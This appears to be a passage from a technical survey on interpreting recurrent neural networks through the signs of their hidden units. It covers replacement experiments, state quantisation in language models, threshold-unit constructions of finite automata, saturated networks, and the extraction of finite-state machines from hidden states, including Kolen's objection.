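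The remaining units in these networks stayed near zero, so rounding them to signs changes their values a lot. This should do little harm here, because the weights involving these units are also near zero, but it's a reason to drop such units before taking signs.

### Probes and open-loop replacement

A trained language model with hundreds of graded units is unlikely to meet the margin condition, so for most networks the evidence has to come from experiments. The easiest experiment is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the output or some fact about the past from the sign vector. A second probe, trained on the full hidden state, provides a baseline. If the two predict equally well, a probe can extract as much of this information from the signs as from the full state.

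As with Göring and colleagues' classifier, however, a good score doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. A unit that reliably turns positive inside quotation marks would give a perfect score even if all its outgoing weights were zero. A flexible probe may also compute the answer itself from signs that only contain the information needed to work it out. Simple probes reduce that risk, and Michalenko and colleagues found that linear decoders of the full hidden state did as well as non-linear ones in their networks. But a linear probe can miss a fact that depends on a combination of signs, such as whether an even number of units are positive, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent.

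Open-loop replacement substitutes the signs for the hidden state only at the readout. At each step, the network's own readout receives the signs multiplied by a fixed scale, without training a new classifier. If the predictions are about as good as before, the readout doesn't need the magnitudes. If they get worse, the scale may be the only problem, because a readout trained on units of typical size 0.3 will be overconfident when every unit has magnitude 1. It's worth trying several scales, but retraining the readout would turn the experiment back into a probe.

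Neither experiment tests whether the signs alone can serve as the network's memory, because the continuous network stores all the information between steps and supplies a new, correct sign vector at each one. Suppose an integrator receives inputs of 0.5 and −0.5 and must output whether its total is positive. Open-loop replacement scores perfectly, because the correct output depends only on the unit's current sign.

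### Closed-loop replacement

In closed-loop replacement, the scaled signs become the state, so the next update starts from $a s$ instead of $h$. With a scale of 1, this turns the integrator into a latch that holds its first sign forever. When its sign is positive, its pre-activation is 0.9 plus or minus 0.5, so it can never turn negative. The original integrator would turn negative after at most two inputs of −0.5.

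*DAMP* (2026), a method for compressing recurrent states, separates the local error that rounding adds at one step from the accumulated error in the state. In a tanh network, a small accumulated error $E$ turns into roughly

$$E'_i \approx (1 - h_i'^2) \sum_j W_{ij} E_j$$

at the next update, and rounding then adds a new local error. The factor in brackets is the slope of tanh, which is close to zero for a saturated unit. In the latch, an old error shrinks to about 0.5% of its size at each step with no input, and in the integrator near zero it keeps 90%. Saturation therefore helps twice: it makes the rounding error small and then wipes out most of what remains.

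Passing closed-loop replacement on long sequences is strong evidence that the network's own weights can maintain and use the memory without magnitudes. A network may fail because it relies on the magnitudes, or because the substituted state is one it never reaches on its own. For example, if a unit's positive values always lie between 0.4 and 0.5, their magnitude carries almost no information, but replacing them with 1 can still disrupt the next step. A network can therefore fail the test even when its signs describe it exactly.

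Three controls help distinguish the explanations. The first replaces $h$ with the average of all recorded states with the same signs, which keeps each unit near its usual magnitude. If the network recovers, the problem was the unfamiliar state. The second adds to $h$ a random vector with the same norm as the residual. If that does as much damage as taking signs, the network is fragile in general, and the failure is weak evidence about magnitudes. The third sets the state to zero, which shows how much the task depends on memory.

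The added loss from closed-loop replacement splits into a readout part and a memory part. Let $L$ be the original loss, $L_{\text{open}}$ the loss with signs only at the readout, and $L_{\text{closed}}$ the loss when the signs are also the state. Then

$$L_{\text{closed}} - L = (L_{\text{open}} - L) + (L_{\text{closed}} - L_{\text{open}}).$$

The first bracket is the error from reading out from signs when they are all correct, and the second is the error from carrying memory in them. At the second step of the two-unit network, open-loop replacement is off by 0.512. Closed-loop replacement gives the signs (+1, −1) and a readout of 0 instead of 1.488, so about a third of the error comes from the readout and the rest from memory. In the integrator, all of the error comes from memory. Either part can be negative if errors cancel.

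Jiang (2026), in *When Dynamic Scaling Fails*, used a similar separation for language models whose recurrent state he rounded to a few bits at every step. In one variant he stopped rounding before the scored text began, so that any remaining loss came from the damaged history. After 512 steps, recomputing the rounding scale at every step gave a lower total loss than a fixed scale in two of three models, but the loss from the damaged history was 0.45 nats higher. After 2,048 steps it was 2.95 nats higher. The total loss alone doesn't show that the early advantage of recomputing came from rounding that added less loss during the scored text.

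### Exchanging residuals

The most direct experiment is to find two histories that end in equal signs but different magnitudes, write their states as $h_1 = a_1 s + r_1$ and $h_2 = a_2 s + r_2$, exchange the residuals $r_1$ and $r_2$, and continue both runs with the same inputs. If only the signs matter, the exchange changes neither run's behavior. If each run behaves as the other would have, the network uses the magnitudes.

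Exchanging only the residuals of two states with the same signs can change those signs. For example, $h_1$ = (0.3, 0.3) and $h_2$ = (0.9, 0.1) have scales of 0.3 and 0.5, and giving $h_1$ the residual of $h_2$ produces (0.7, −0.1). It is safer to exchange the scale as well. Since the signs are equal, this exchanges the whole states, so each run continues from a state that the network really reached. The experiment then tests whether a sample of pairs satisfies the definition of an exact sign description, and a failure cannot be due to an artificial state.

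For a single unit, the residual is always zero, so only the scale can be exchanged. One input of 0.5 takes the integrator from zero to 0.462, and two take it to 0.724. After a further input of −0.5, the first run is at −0.08 and the second at 0.15. Exchanging the magnitudes before that last input swaps the two outcomes. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences* (2024) describes small gated networks that mark positions in a sequence by magnitude, and these should show similar effects.

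Suitable pairs are hard to find. Two unrelated histories will rarely agree on all 300 signs, and those that do may have such similar recent inputs that their magnitudes are nearly the same too. Exchanging almost identical residuals is uninformative, so the results should include the distance between them. One can require a match only on the units that affect behaviour, but this allows signs to differ elsewhere. The continuation also has to be long and varied enough, because a magnitude that records the depth of nested brackets may make no difference until the brackets close.

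### Measurements in trained language models

No one appears to have published a measurement of how a trained recurrent language model performs when it runs on only the signs of its hidden state. The nearest experiments round the recurrent states of newer models to between three and eight bits. These models use linear attention or state-space layers, which carry a matrix of numbers from one token to the next. The update is linear in that matrix, with no tanh to push the entries towards plus or minus one, so the results are a poor guide to a saturated Elman network. Many of the models also contain ordinary attention layers, which give them a second way to use earlier text.

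Jiang tested two small Qwen3.5 models and Mamba-2-1.3B, keeping everything except the recurrent state at full precision. In the Qwen models, 8-bit states passed a recall test at every length he measured, 4-bit states failed as the text got longer, and 3-bit states failed immediately, although three bits allow seven levels per entry. In all three models, rounding the state to 4 bits with a scale recomputed at each step was worse than discarding the state altogether. Giving each group of 32 channels its own fixed scale made the rounded state better than none.

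The recomputed scale created a feedback loop. Rounding errors enlarged the state, which enlarged the scale, which made the next rounding coarser. When Jiang took the scale from an unrounded copy of the model, the growth disappeared, but the added loss in the smaller Qwen model fell only from 5.39 to 3.57 nats. A closed-loop experiment with signs should likewise fix its scale in advance, and even then it may fail for lack of resolution. The result also depends on the task. With some 4-bit states, the model could still retrieve a planted fact even though its perplexity on ordinary text was eight times higher.

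In *STEPQuant*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how rounding the state affects accuracy in a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, on seven benchmarks that require long answers. Average accuracy was 80.6% with a 32-bit state, 71.9% with 8 bits, 45.0% with 6 and 12.7% with 4. The model computes each output before it rounds the new state for storage, so rounding affects accuracy only through the state carried to later steps. Across 2,304 parts of the state, those that forget more slowly tended to accumulate larger errors.

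Yao and colleagues brought accuracy back to 80.6% at about 6.4 bits per entry with better rounding, using more bits where errors last longest and fitting separate scales to rows and columns. *LeapQuant* (2026) rounds the state only once per window of tokens, so errors have fewer chances to build up, and matches 32-bit accuracy with 8 bits. A model's failure under a crude code is therefore weak evidence that it needs the lost precision. The same caution would apply to signs with a single shared scale.

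The closest published figures for LSTMs come from networks trained with binary activations, rather than networks whose activations were replaced by their signs after training. *Loss-aware Binarization of Deep Networks* reports a cross-entropy of 1.376 on *War and Peace* for an LSTM trained with binary weights and activations, compared with 1.268 at full precision.

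## What two-valued units can compute, and why trained units settle near plus or minus one

A recurrent network with $k$ two-valued units has at most $2^k$ hidden states, which limits what it can do on long inputs. Suppose it must accept only strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. To distinguish every count of a's from 0 to $2^k$, it would need $2^k + 1$ states, at least one more than it has. Two different counts, $m$ and $n$, must therefore leave it in the same state. If it accepts $m$ a's followed by $m$ b's, it also wrongly accepts $n$ a's followed by $m$ b's.

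A network with finitely many states is a finite automaton, so it can recognise only regular languages. In practice this limit is often far off. Ten two-valued units give 1,024 states, enough to count to about a thousand, and 300 units give about $2 \times 10^{90}$. For a network of that size, whether the weights can use the states matters more than how many there are.

### Building an automaton from threshold units

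Conversely, threshold units can imitate any finite automaton. Svete and Cotterell, in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*, describe a construction that goes back to Marvin Minsky in 1954. Its units output 1 if their pre-activation is positive and 0 otherwise. Using −1 instead of 0 changes only the weights and biases.

The network has one unit for each pair of automaton state and input symbol. Exactly one unit is on at a time, and it records the current state and the symbol that led there. At the next step, the recurrent weights add 1 to the unit for every pair that the automaton could reach from its current state. The input weights add 1 to every unit whose pair contains the symbol just read. Every unit has a bias of −1, so its total is positive only if it receives both contributions.

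For the parity automaton, this takes four units. Starting from "even" and reading a 1 gives the following sums.

| Unit | From the state "even" | From the input 1 | Bias | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, entered on 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Even, entered on 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd, entered on 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Odd, entered on 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The network uses four units for a machine with two states, and one unit would not be enough. A single unit would have to turn on when exactly one of the old parity and the input is 1. Its weighted sum would have to be positive when only one of them is 1, and not positive when both are 0. Any such sum is also positive when both are 1, so a single threshold unit would turn on when it should stay off.

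Two units can do it. With $u_1$ and $u_2$ as their outputs and $H$ as the threshold function,

$$u_1' = H(u_1 - u_2 + x - 0.5), \qquad u_2' = H(u_1 - u_2 + x - 1.5),$$

and the parity is $u_1 - u_2$. The first unit turns on if the old parity or the input is 1, and the second only if both are. This network uses three patterns for two automaton states, since (0, 0) and (1, 1) both mean "even". Carrasco and colleagues likewise note that some architectures can represent a machine only in a version with extra states.

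### How many units an automaton needs

Minsky's construction needs $mN$ units for an automaton with $N$ states and $m$ input symbols. Svete and Cotterell cite two improvements. Dewdney reduced the number to about $m N^{3/4}$ in 1977, and Indyk reduced it to about $m\sqrt{N}$ in 1995. Indyk also proved that some automata require that many. For 10,000 states and two symbols, the three formulas give 20,000, 2,000 and 200 units, ignoring constant factors in the last two.

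Fourteen two-valued units are enough to give each of 10,000 states its own label, but computing the next label can take many more. An arbitrary automaton with $N$ states has $N$ unrelated table entries for each symbol, while a network with $D$ units has only $D^2$ recurrent weights. Unless each weight encodes a lot of information, $D$ has to be at least around $\sqrt{N}$.

Automata with more structure can need far fewer units. Carrasco and colleagues cite a result by Šíma and Wiedermann that the number of threshold units needs to grow only in proportion to the length of the regular expression, a compact formula for a regular language. They also cite Šíma's proof that networks with smooth units can stably imitate any threshold network, so these constructions also work with graded units and finite weights. In one of Carrasco and colleagues' own constructions, the necessary weight grows more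 slowly than the logarithm of the largest number of states that lead to the same next state on the same symbol.

Twenty binary units could implement an automaton with two states or one with up to about a million, so we can't infer much about how complicated the automaton is from the number of units.

### Assigning probabilities to strings

Language models assign probabilities to strings instead of only accepting or rejecting them. Svete and Cotterell proved that Elman language models with threshold units can represent the distributions of deterministic probabilistic finite automata and no others. In these automata, each state has probabilities for the next symbol and for ending the string, and the current state and symbol determine the next state.

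Making each hidden vector a state turns a network into a machine. Converting a machine into a network uses Minsky's construction for the transitions and stores the logarithms of each state's probabilities in the readout weights. Only one unit is on at a time, so the readout selects that unit's column of weights, and the softmax function turns the logarithms back into probabilities. A probability of exactly zero requires a weight of minus infinity.

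Some very simple random processes fall outside this class. In Svete and Cotterell's example, the process starts the string with "a" and picks one of two hidden modes with equal probability. In one mode, each later symbol is "b" with probability 0.9 and "c" with probability 0.1. The other mode swaps these probabilities. The string ends at the first "c".

A reader who sees only the symbols should give another "b" a probability of 0.5 after the initial "a", 0.82 after one "b", 0.890 after two and 0.899 after three. The probability keeps rising toward 0.9 but never reaches it. A network with $2^k$ states can make at most $2^k$ different predictions, so it can't reproduce this endless sequence exactly. It can come very close, though, because a fixed prediction of 0.9 from the third "b" onward is off by at most about 0.001.

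Indyk's saving does not extend to all probabilistic automata. Some with $N$ states need a number of units proportional to $N$, even though a smaller network could follow their transitions. Svete and Cotterell explain that an automaton can have unrelated probabilities in every state, while a network computes all its predictions with one shared readout matrix. With $m$ symbols and an end marker, each state has $m$ free probabilities, so $N$ states have $mN$. A readout from $D$ units has only $mD$ useful weights, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. $D$ must therefore be about as large as $N$ to match an arbitrary choice of probabilities.

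These constructions show what is possible, but Svete and Cotterell think trained language models are unlikely to learn them, because such models usually spread information over many units. The binary outputs add no computing power in Minsky's construction, because the sums are always −1, 0 or 1 and a ReLU would give the same results.

### Taking the weights to infinity

Trained networks usually have graded units and finite weights. William Merrill proposed studying a simplified version of each one by multiplying all its parameters $\theta$ by a number $\lambda$ and letting $\lambda$ grow without limit:

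$$f_{\text{sat}}(x; \theta) = \lim_{\lambda \to \infty} f(x; \lambda\theta).$$

*Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) called this the asymptotic network. Merrill later renamed it the saturated network, partly because Karpathy and colleagues had already used "saturated" in a similar sense. According to *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021), its purpose is to exclude representations that seem impractical or impossible to learn.

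As a network's weights and biases are scaled up towards infinity, the output of each tanh unit approaches 1 if its pre-activation is positive and −1 if it is negative. Apart from ties at zero, a saturated Elman network therefore behaves like the original, unscaled network with its hidden state replaced by its signs at every step before being fed back. It has finitely many states, and since threshold units can simulate any finite automaton, saturated Elman networks recognise exactly the regular languages.

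Saturation can change what a network does. It turns the earlier leaky integrator into a latch, as closed-loop replacement did. The theory describes the latch, which may have little to do with how the integrator solved its task.

Saturated LSTMs aren't limited to finitely many states. As *Theory of Saturated Neural Networks*, Merrill's summary of his paper, explains, their gates become 0 or 1, and each memory cell follows

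$$c' = \alpha c + \beta,$$

where $\alpha$ is 0 or 1 and $\beta$ is −1, 0 or 1. The cell can therefore count up, count down or reset. After $n$ steps from zero, it can hold any of $2n + 1$ whole numbers, and its sign reveals only whether the count is positive. In a GRU, by contrast, a gate of 0 or 1 makes each unit either keep its old value or take the new one, so a saturated GRU remains finite-state.

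This division matches experiments by Weiss and colleagues, cited by Merrill, in which LSTMs learned to count but simple recurrent networks and GRUs did not. But in Merrill's own experiments without regularisation (constraints during training that discourage fragile solutions), all three architectures learned a language whose strings are $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's and a final "c", which requires counting. So the simple networks and GRUs must have used something their saturated versions lack. A graded unit could, for example, store a count in its magnitude, at least until the values for different counts become too close to tell apart.

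Merrill found that a little noise in the activations seemed to prevent such strategies. He suggested that the saturated theory might describe what noise-regularised networks can learn from natural language, but his counting experiments didn't test this conjecture. The theory also doesn't account for graded probabilities. If the readout weights grow to infinity too, softmax gives all the probability to the highest-scoring symbol.

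### The arithmetic matters too

Theorists have reached conflicting conclusions about what recurrent networks can compute. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in 1992 that recurrent networks with exact arithmetic can carry out any computation, while in Merrill's limit simple recurrent networks are finite-state. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) traces the conflict to different assumptions about arithmetic, and treats the available numbers, the rounding rule and the order of operations as part of the network.

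In their account, each input symbol defines a map from the set of states to itself, and a string applies these maps one after another. The maps produced by all possible strings form the network's transition monoid. A language also has a monoid, which describes how strings change the information that must be remembered. The network can recognise the language only if the network's monoid contains the language's monoid, in a precise sense called division. For parity, the symbol 1 must swap "even" and "odd", so the network needs a map that swaps two states.

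Nowak and colleagues apply this to diagonal state-space models, in which each number in the state follows its own update, $q' = aq + b$. The input determines $a$ and $b$, and $a$ is never negative in the basic version. A larger $q$ therefore never gives a smaller result, either in exact arithmetic or with standard floating-point rounding. A swap would have to reverse the order of two numbers, so no combination of these updates can produce one. Nowak and colleagues show that stacking layers doesn't help, so these models can't compute parity for strings of every length.

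The same formula works with unsigned integers that wrap around. Suppose the state is a 4-bit integer, from 0 to 15, that starts at 15 and increases by 8 whenever the input is 1. The first 1 takes it to 23, which wraps around to 7, and the next takes it back to 15. The state is 15 after an even number of 1s and 7 after an odd number.

The abstract claims that unsigned integers allow "every even-modulus counter", meaning a network that counts 1s modulo any even number. But according to a corollary in the appendix, neither floating-point numbers nor wrapping integers let a network test whether the count of 1s is a multiple of n if n isn't a power of two. Counting modulo 2, 4 or 8 is possible with enough bits, but counting modulo 6 isn't.

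These results concern diagonal state-space models. An Elman network with threshold units has no such difficulty with 3 or 6, because Minsky's construction covers every finite automaton. Its sums are small whole numbers, which floating-point arithmetic represents exactly. What a network can compute also depends on more than its number of bits. For parity, a single bit that wraps around can follow $q' = q + x \pmod 2$, whereas threshold units need two bits. Nowak and colleagues make no claim about whether training would find any of these solutions.

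### How training produces near-binary units

A unit that stores one bit through its own feedback needs two stable values. With no input, the unit $h' = \tanh(wh)$ has only one resting value, zero, when $w$ is between 0 and 1, but two stable values of opposite sign when $w$ is above 1.

| Weight of the unit on itself | Stable values |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | ±0.50 |
| 1.5 | ±0.86 |
| 2 | ±0.96 |
| 3 | ±0.995 |

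Long-term memory can therefore make a unit two-valued without pushing it close to plus or minus one. Carrasco and colleagues point out that the derivatives vanish when units saturate, so gradient training may even discourage full saturation.

Noise makes it useful for a network to move its hidden values closer to plus or minus one. Carrasco and colleagues cite a 1996 theorem by Casey that a network imitating an automaton correctly despite bounded noise must keep a separate region of hidden-state space for each automaton state, though these regions don't have to be near the corners. Gaussian noise is harder to withstand because it has no upper limit. Maass and Sontag showed in 1999 that networks with this kind of noise can't recognise all regular languages.

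Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained Elman networks with Gaussian noise that depends on each unit's previous activation:

$$h' = \tanh(W h + U x + b + h \odot \xi).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, and $\xi$ contains fresh random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $\nu$, usually 1. They also used an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the training loss and so pushes unnecessary weights towards zero.

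Ordinary noise would conflict with this penalty. The penalty would push an unneeded unit towards zero, where tanh is steepest and noise changes the output most, and the noise would push the unit away from zero again. Multiplying the noise by the unit's previous activation avoids the conflict, because a unit at zero then receives no noise.

When a unit stays at magnitude $m$, small noise changes its output by roughly $\nu m(1 - m^2)$, where $\nu m$ is the size of the noise and $1 - m^2$ is the slope of tanh.

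| Magnitude of the unit | 0 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output noise for $\nu$ = 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Noise of size 1 is too large for these figures to be exact, but they show why intermediate values are a disadvantage. A unit can avoid the noise by staying silent or by saturating, and the L1 penalty pushes it towards silence unless the unit is necessary for the task. Oliva and Lago-Fernández compared typical units from networks trained with and without noise. The activations of the unit trained without noise covered the whole range from −1 to 1, while those of the unit trained with noise stayed at the two ends.

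### The extracted automata

Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained their 20-unit networks on nine regular languages and on adding numbers in base 2 and base 4. The languages were strings with an even number of a's, strings that start with "b" and end with "a", and the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages. After every symbol, the network had to decide whether the string since the last separator belonged to the language. The networks reached 100% accuracy on the training and validation data for every task.

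The third Tomita grammar forbids an odd-length run of b's after an odd-length run of a's. In the network trained on it, only four units were active. They could have produced 16 sign patterns, but only eight occurred over 100,000 symbols of validation data, and the hidden states with each pattern formed a tight cluster.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández wrote the transitions between clusters in a table and merged the clusters that no future input could distinguish. This produced the smallest possible automaton for the language, which has five states whose meanings can be read from the transitions.

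| What the state records | Accept? | Clusters merged | After a | After b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no odd run of a's to remember | Yes | 3 | B | A |
| B: odd run of a's | Yes | 1 | A | C |
| C: odd run of a's, then odd run of b's | No | 1 | E | D |
| D: odd run of a's, then even run of b's | Yes | 1 | B | C |
| E: rule broken for good | No | 2 | E | E |

The separator returns the machine to A. Three sign patterns correspond to A and two to E, so the signs of the active units make distinctions the task doesn't need. The sign patterns describe the network's behaviour exactly on these data, but less compactly than the five-state machine. Oliva and Lago-Fernández recovered the minimal automaton in the same way for all the tasks.

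In the network for base-4 addition, six units were active and formed 14 clusters. Only one of the six had recurrent connections to the hidden layer, so it presumably stored the carry, the only information that must pass from one digit to the next. The network recomputed the other five from the current digits and the carry.

### Long strings and disturbances

Oliva and Lago-Fernández then tested the networks on strings of a million symbols, although the training strings had no more than about 100. They trained 20 networks for each task and ran each on 100 long strings. The noise-trained networks stayed at 100% accuracy throughout. A standard LSTM began making mistakes after about 300,000 symbols on the third Tomita grammar, and much earlier on the language of strings that start with "b" and end with "a".

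These two languages, the only ones with plotted results, mainly test whether a network can hold a fact for a very long time. If the test strings were random, like the training data, nearly all of them would soon break the rule of the third Tomita grammar. The correct answer would then stay "no", and the network would only have to remain in state E. The other language requires the network to remember whether the first symbol was "b". Parity would be a harder test because every "a" changes the state.

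The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of binary units. The noisy Elman network and the standard LSTM differ in architecture as well as in training, and an LSTM trained with similar noise might have stayed accurate for longer.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández added noise to the hidden states and measured how well the network recovered, for every starting cluster and every input string of length five. They used noise levels of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and at each level the average distance from the expected clusters fell almost to zero. If these levels are standard deviations, changing the sign of a unit at 1 would take a deviation of at least five standard deviations, even at the highest level. The test therefore shows that the network corrects small errors in magnitude, but not that it could recover from a flipped sign.

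### How far the result carries

A small finite automaton can solve each of these tasks exactly, so the networks could become nearly binary without losing accuracy. A language model might lose accuracy if its units did the same, because graded information may help it predict text, as in the example with two hidden modes. The experiments also used noise and a penalty chosen to discourage intermediate values. The results show that training can produce near-binary units under this pressure, but a tanh network trained without it may keep using the whole range.

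Units trained with this kind of noise can still be hard to interpret. *Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks* (Oliva and Lago-Fernández, 2020) used it for addition in larger bases. In base 2, three units were active and each had a clear role: one held the carry, one held the previous carry, and one computed an exclusive-or. In base 10, ten units were active, and only the one that held the carry was easy to interpret. The paper omits the extracted automaton because it was so complex.

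Much of that complexity arose because the recurrent units had to compute the answer as well as store the carry. When Oliva and Lago-Fernández added a separate feedforward layer to compute the output digit, only two recurrent units remained active in base 10, and both helped handle the carry. The researchers found the same solution in every base they tried.

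## Reading a finite-state machine out of a continuous hidden state

Oliva and Lago-Fernández could write their networks out as small tables because noise during training had pushed the hidden states into tight clusters. Most trained networks don't have such tight clusters, so someone has to decide which real-valued states to treat as the same before writing a table. By the early 1990s, critics were arguing that some extracted machines reflected this decision more than they reflected the network.

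### From recorded states to a table

The usual procedure is to divide the space of hidden states into cells, then run the network on many inputs and record, for each cell and input symbol, which cell comes next and what the network outputs. The last step, minimisation, merges cells that lead to the same outputs for every future input sequence.

The two-unit threshold network for parity is a small example. It visits three patterns, and a record of its runs gives this table.

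| Cell | Output | Next cell after 0 | Next cell after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | even | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | odd | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | even | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

The cells (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same output and the same successors, so no later input can distinguish them. Merging them leaves the two-state parity machine.

Tables from larger networks usually have gaps, where a cell never occurred with some input, and conflicts, where one cell and one input led to different cells on different occasions. Conflicts are the bigger problem because an automaton allows only one next state for each state and input. A majority vote over the recorded transitions gives a valid automaton, but it discards the evidence that the cell contained hidden states that go on to behave differently.

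### Where to draw the cells

Taking signs divides the space wherever a unit equals zero. With $n$ units this gives $2^n$ cells, called orthants, which are like the four quadrants of a plane. The boundaries are fixed before anyone records a state, so nobody can adjust them to get a nicer machine. But a boundary may split a cluster that sits near zero, and two clusters that mean different things may share an orthant.

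Other methods fit the cells to the data. K-means clustering groups the recorded states around $k$ centres, with $k$ chosen by the researcher. Das and Mozer clustered the states during training, assuming that the network's true state belongs to a finite set and that inaccurate weights have added noise to it. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, extracted machines from a network's functional behaviour, without regard to its architecture or weights.

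State merging starts with a machine that has too many states and combines similar ones. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) first builds a prefix tree, which has one state for each distinct prefix of the sample strings. The string "ab" has three prefixes: the empty string, "a" and "ab". Two states are then merged if the network accepts both or rejects both and the cosine between their hidden states exceeds $1 - \kappa$, where $\kappa$ is a small tolerance. Merging creates loops, which let the machine process strings that weren't in the sample.

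They tested this on tanh networks with 100 units, trained on the seven Tomita grammars. With 300 sample strings and $\kappa = 0.01$, they recovered the correct automaton for the first six grammars in every run. For the seventh, the extracted machines averaged 99.6% accuracy and were fully correct in three of five runs. A k-means baseline with 20 clusters matched these results on the first six grammars but reached only 57% accuracy on the seventh.

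The extracted machine depends heavily on the tolerance $\kappa$. For the language of repeated "ab", $\kappa = 0.5$ produced a machine that accepted only the empty string. With $\kappa = 0.01$ the machine was correct but had many redundant states, which minimisation reduced to the correct two. Cells that are too small do little harm because minimisation can merge the redundant states, but minimisation can't separate states that an earlier step wrongly merged.

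Merrill and Tsilivis also connect their rule to signs. Scale each hidden state to length 1, and suppose it lies within $\varepsilon$ of its sign vector, also scaled to length 1. With $d$ units, two states that pass the cosine test must have equal signs if

$$\sqrt{\kappa} < \sqrt{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} - \varepsilon\right).$$

This is because two different sign vectors of length 1 are at least $2/\sqrt{d}$ apart, while the sign vectors of the two states are at most $\sqrt{2\kappa} + 2\varepsilon$ apart. For 100 units and $\kappa = 0.01$, $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.029 to guarantee that the two states have the same signs. This limit is strict enough to exclude a state with magnitudes spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, which has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.030. The researchers extracted good automata without measuring saturation, so we can't tell from their results whether the sign cells would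 have worked as well.

| Partition | Two states share a cell if | What the researcher sets | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | every unit is on the same side of zero | nothing | boundaries in the wrong place |
| k-means | they have the same nearest centre | number of clusters | joining close states with different futures |
| State merging | they point in similar directions and give the same output | tolerance | merging too much |
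| Learned code | a trained encoder gives them the same code | length of the code | poor coding of rare states |
| Integer lattice | they lie at the same lattice point | form of the lattice | continuous quantities that fit no lattice |

### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen argues against extracting finite-state machines by clustering hidden states. By the textbook definition he uses, two situations are the same state if and only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Clustering methods don't check this, but group hidden states that are close together and assume that they lead to the same future outputs.

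That assumption fails for networks that are sensitive to initial conditions, where the distance between nearby states grows exponentially. Kolen's example has three tanh units and no input, and the sign of the first unit determines the output, which is A if the unit is negative and B otherwise. He started a thousand copies of the network from states within 0.01 of one point. After ten steps they all gave A, but after seventeen some gave A and others B, and after fifty their states had spread over the full range the network visits.

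Dividing such a system into cells makes it look random. One of Kolen's simpler examples doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the fractional part. Suppose an observer writes A for numbers below 1/3, B for the middle third and C for the rest. Then 0.1 goes to 0.2, which is A, while 0.2 goes to 0.4, which is B. In the observer's record, A is sometimes followed by A and sometimes by B, although the rule is deterministic. Smaller cells only postpone the problem, since two numbers a millionth apart are more than 0.1 apart after 17 doublings. Kolen also says it is very hard, and probably intractable, to tell a random machine with few states from a deterministic one with many.

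A network can appear random without sensitivity. Under constant input, the signs of the two-unit Elman network from the earlier examples stay the same for twelve steps before one flips. Someone who saw only the signs might conclude that the network leaves its first state at random.

Kolen also argues that the observer's choice of cells can determine what kind of machine appears. In *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, Kolen and Pollack (1993) imagine a point moving around a circle at constant speed. At regular intervals an observer writes "r" if the point is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. The record alternates between runs of r's and runs of l's, and neighbouring runs differ in length by at most one. The sequences from points with different speeds together form a context-free language that no finite automaton can recognise. If the observer adds a third region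 in the middle, the same points produce a context-sensitive language, a still harder class.

Kolen and Pollack argue that a single system whose speed drifts slowly shows the same patterns as the pooled speeds. This is their reply to the objection that pooling is unfair because, with two regions, one point at a fixed speed produces at most three kinds of sequence. In their version, the observer again reads the sign of a tanh coordinate.

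Kolen concedes that an automaton doesn't have to describe the network it came from if the engineer only wanted the automaton and discards the network afterwards. It does have to for interpretability, because the aim is to understand the network itself.

### Stability, long strings and fixed outputs

The most direct reply to the argument from sensitivity is to show that a particular network isn't sensitive. The margin condition proves this for some saturated networks, and Oliva and Lago-Fernández showed experimentally that their noise-trained networks return to the expected clusters after a disturbance. Stability keeps nearby states from drifting apart, but it doesn't guarantee that a given cell meets the definition of a state. The leaky integrator is stable, because any two of its states get closer each time they receive the same input, yet its signs don't describe it exactly.

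Other researchers pointed to behaviour on long strings. Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, reported networks that correctly recognise strings of arbitrary length. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* describes networks that were trained only on short strings but often classified every test string correctly, at lengths up to 1,000. If small differences in the state grew exponentially and affected the output, errors should appear well before that length. These results are good evidence against such harmful sensitivity, but they don't validate the cells of any extracted machine, because the tests never use those cells.

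We can't assume that every recurrent network works as a finite-state machine. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén say that recurrent networks can represent an automaton's states as regions of hidden-state space, but they also describe networks that learn context-free and context-sensitive languages by using the transient movement of their activations.

A network can also be designed to avoid sensitivity. Kolen discusses work by Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, who replaced the continuous state with the output of a step function. He criticizes their claim that the network clusters its own states, since step units can only produce the corners of a cube, as in a digital circuit. That may be a fair criticism of the word "cluster", but it also implies that the sensitivity objection doesn't apply to these networks. Each sign cell contains only one hidden state, so it can't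 contain states with different futures.

The problem raised by the rotating point is less serious for language recognisers. In that example, going from two regions to three also changed the symbols the observer wrote down, and therefore the language. The task fixes a recogniser's outputs as accept or reject. Every regular language has exactly one smallest automaton, so any two correct and complete tables for it reduce to the same machine, however the observer drew the cells.

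### Putting the code inside the network

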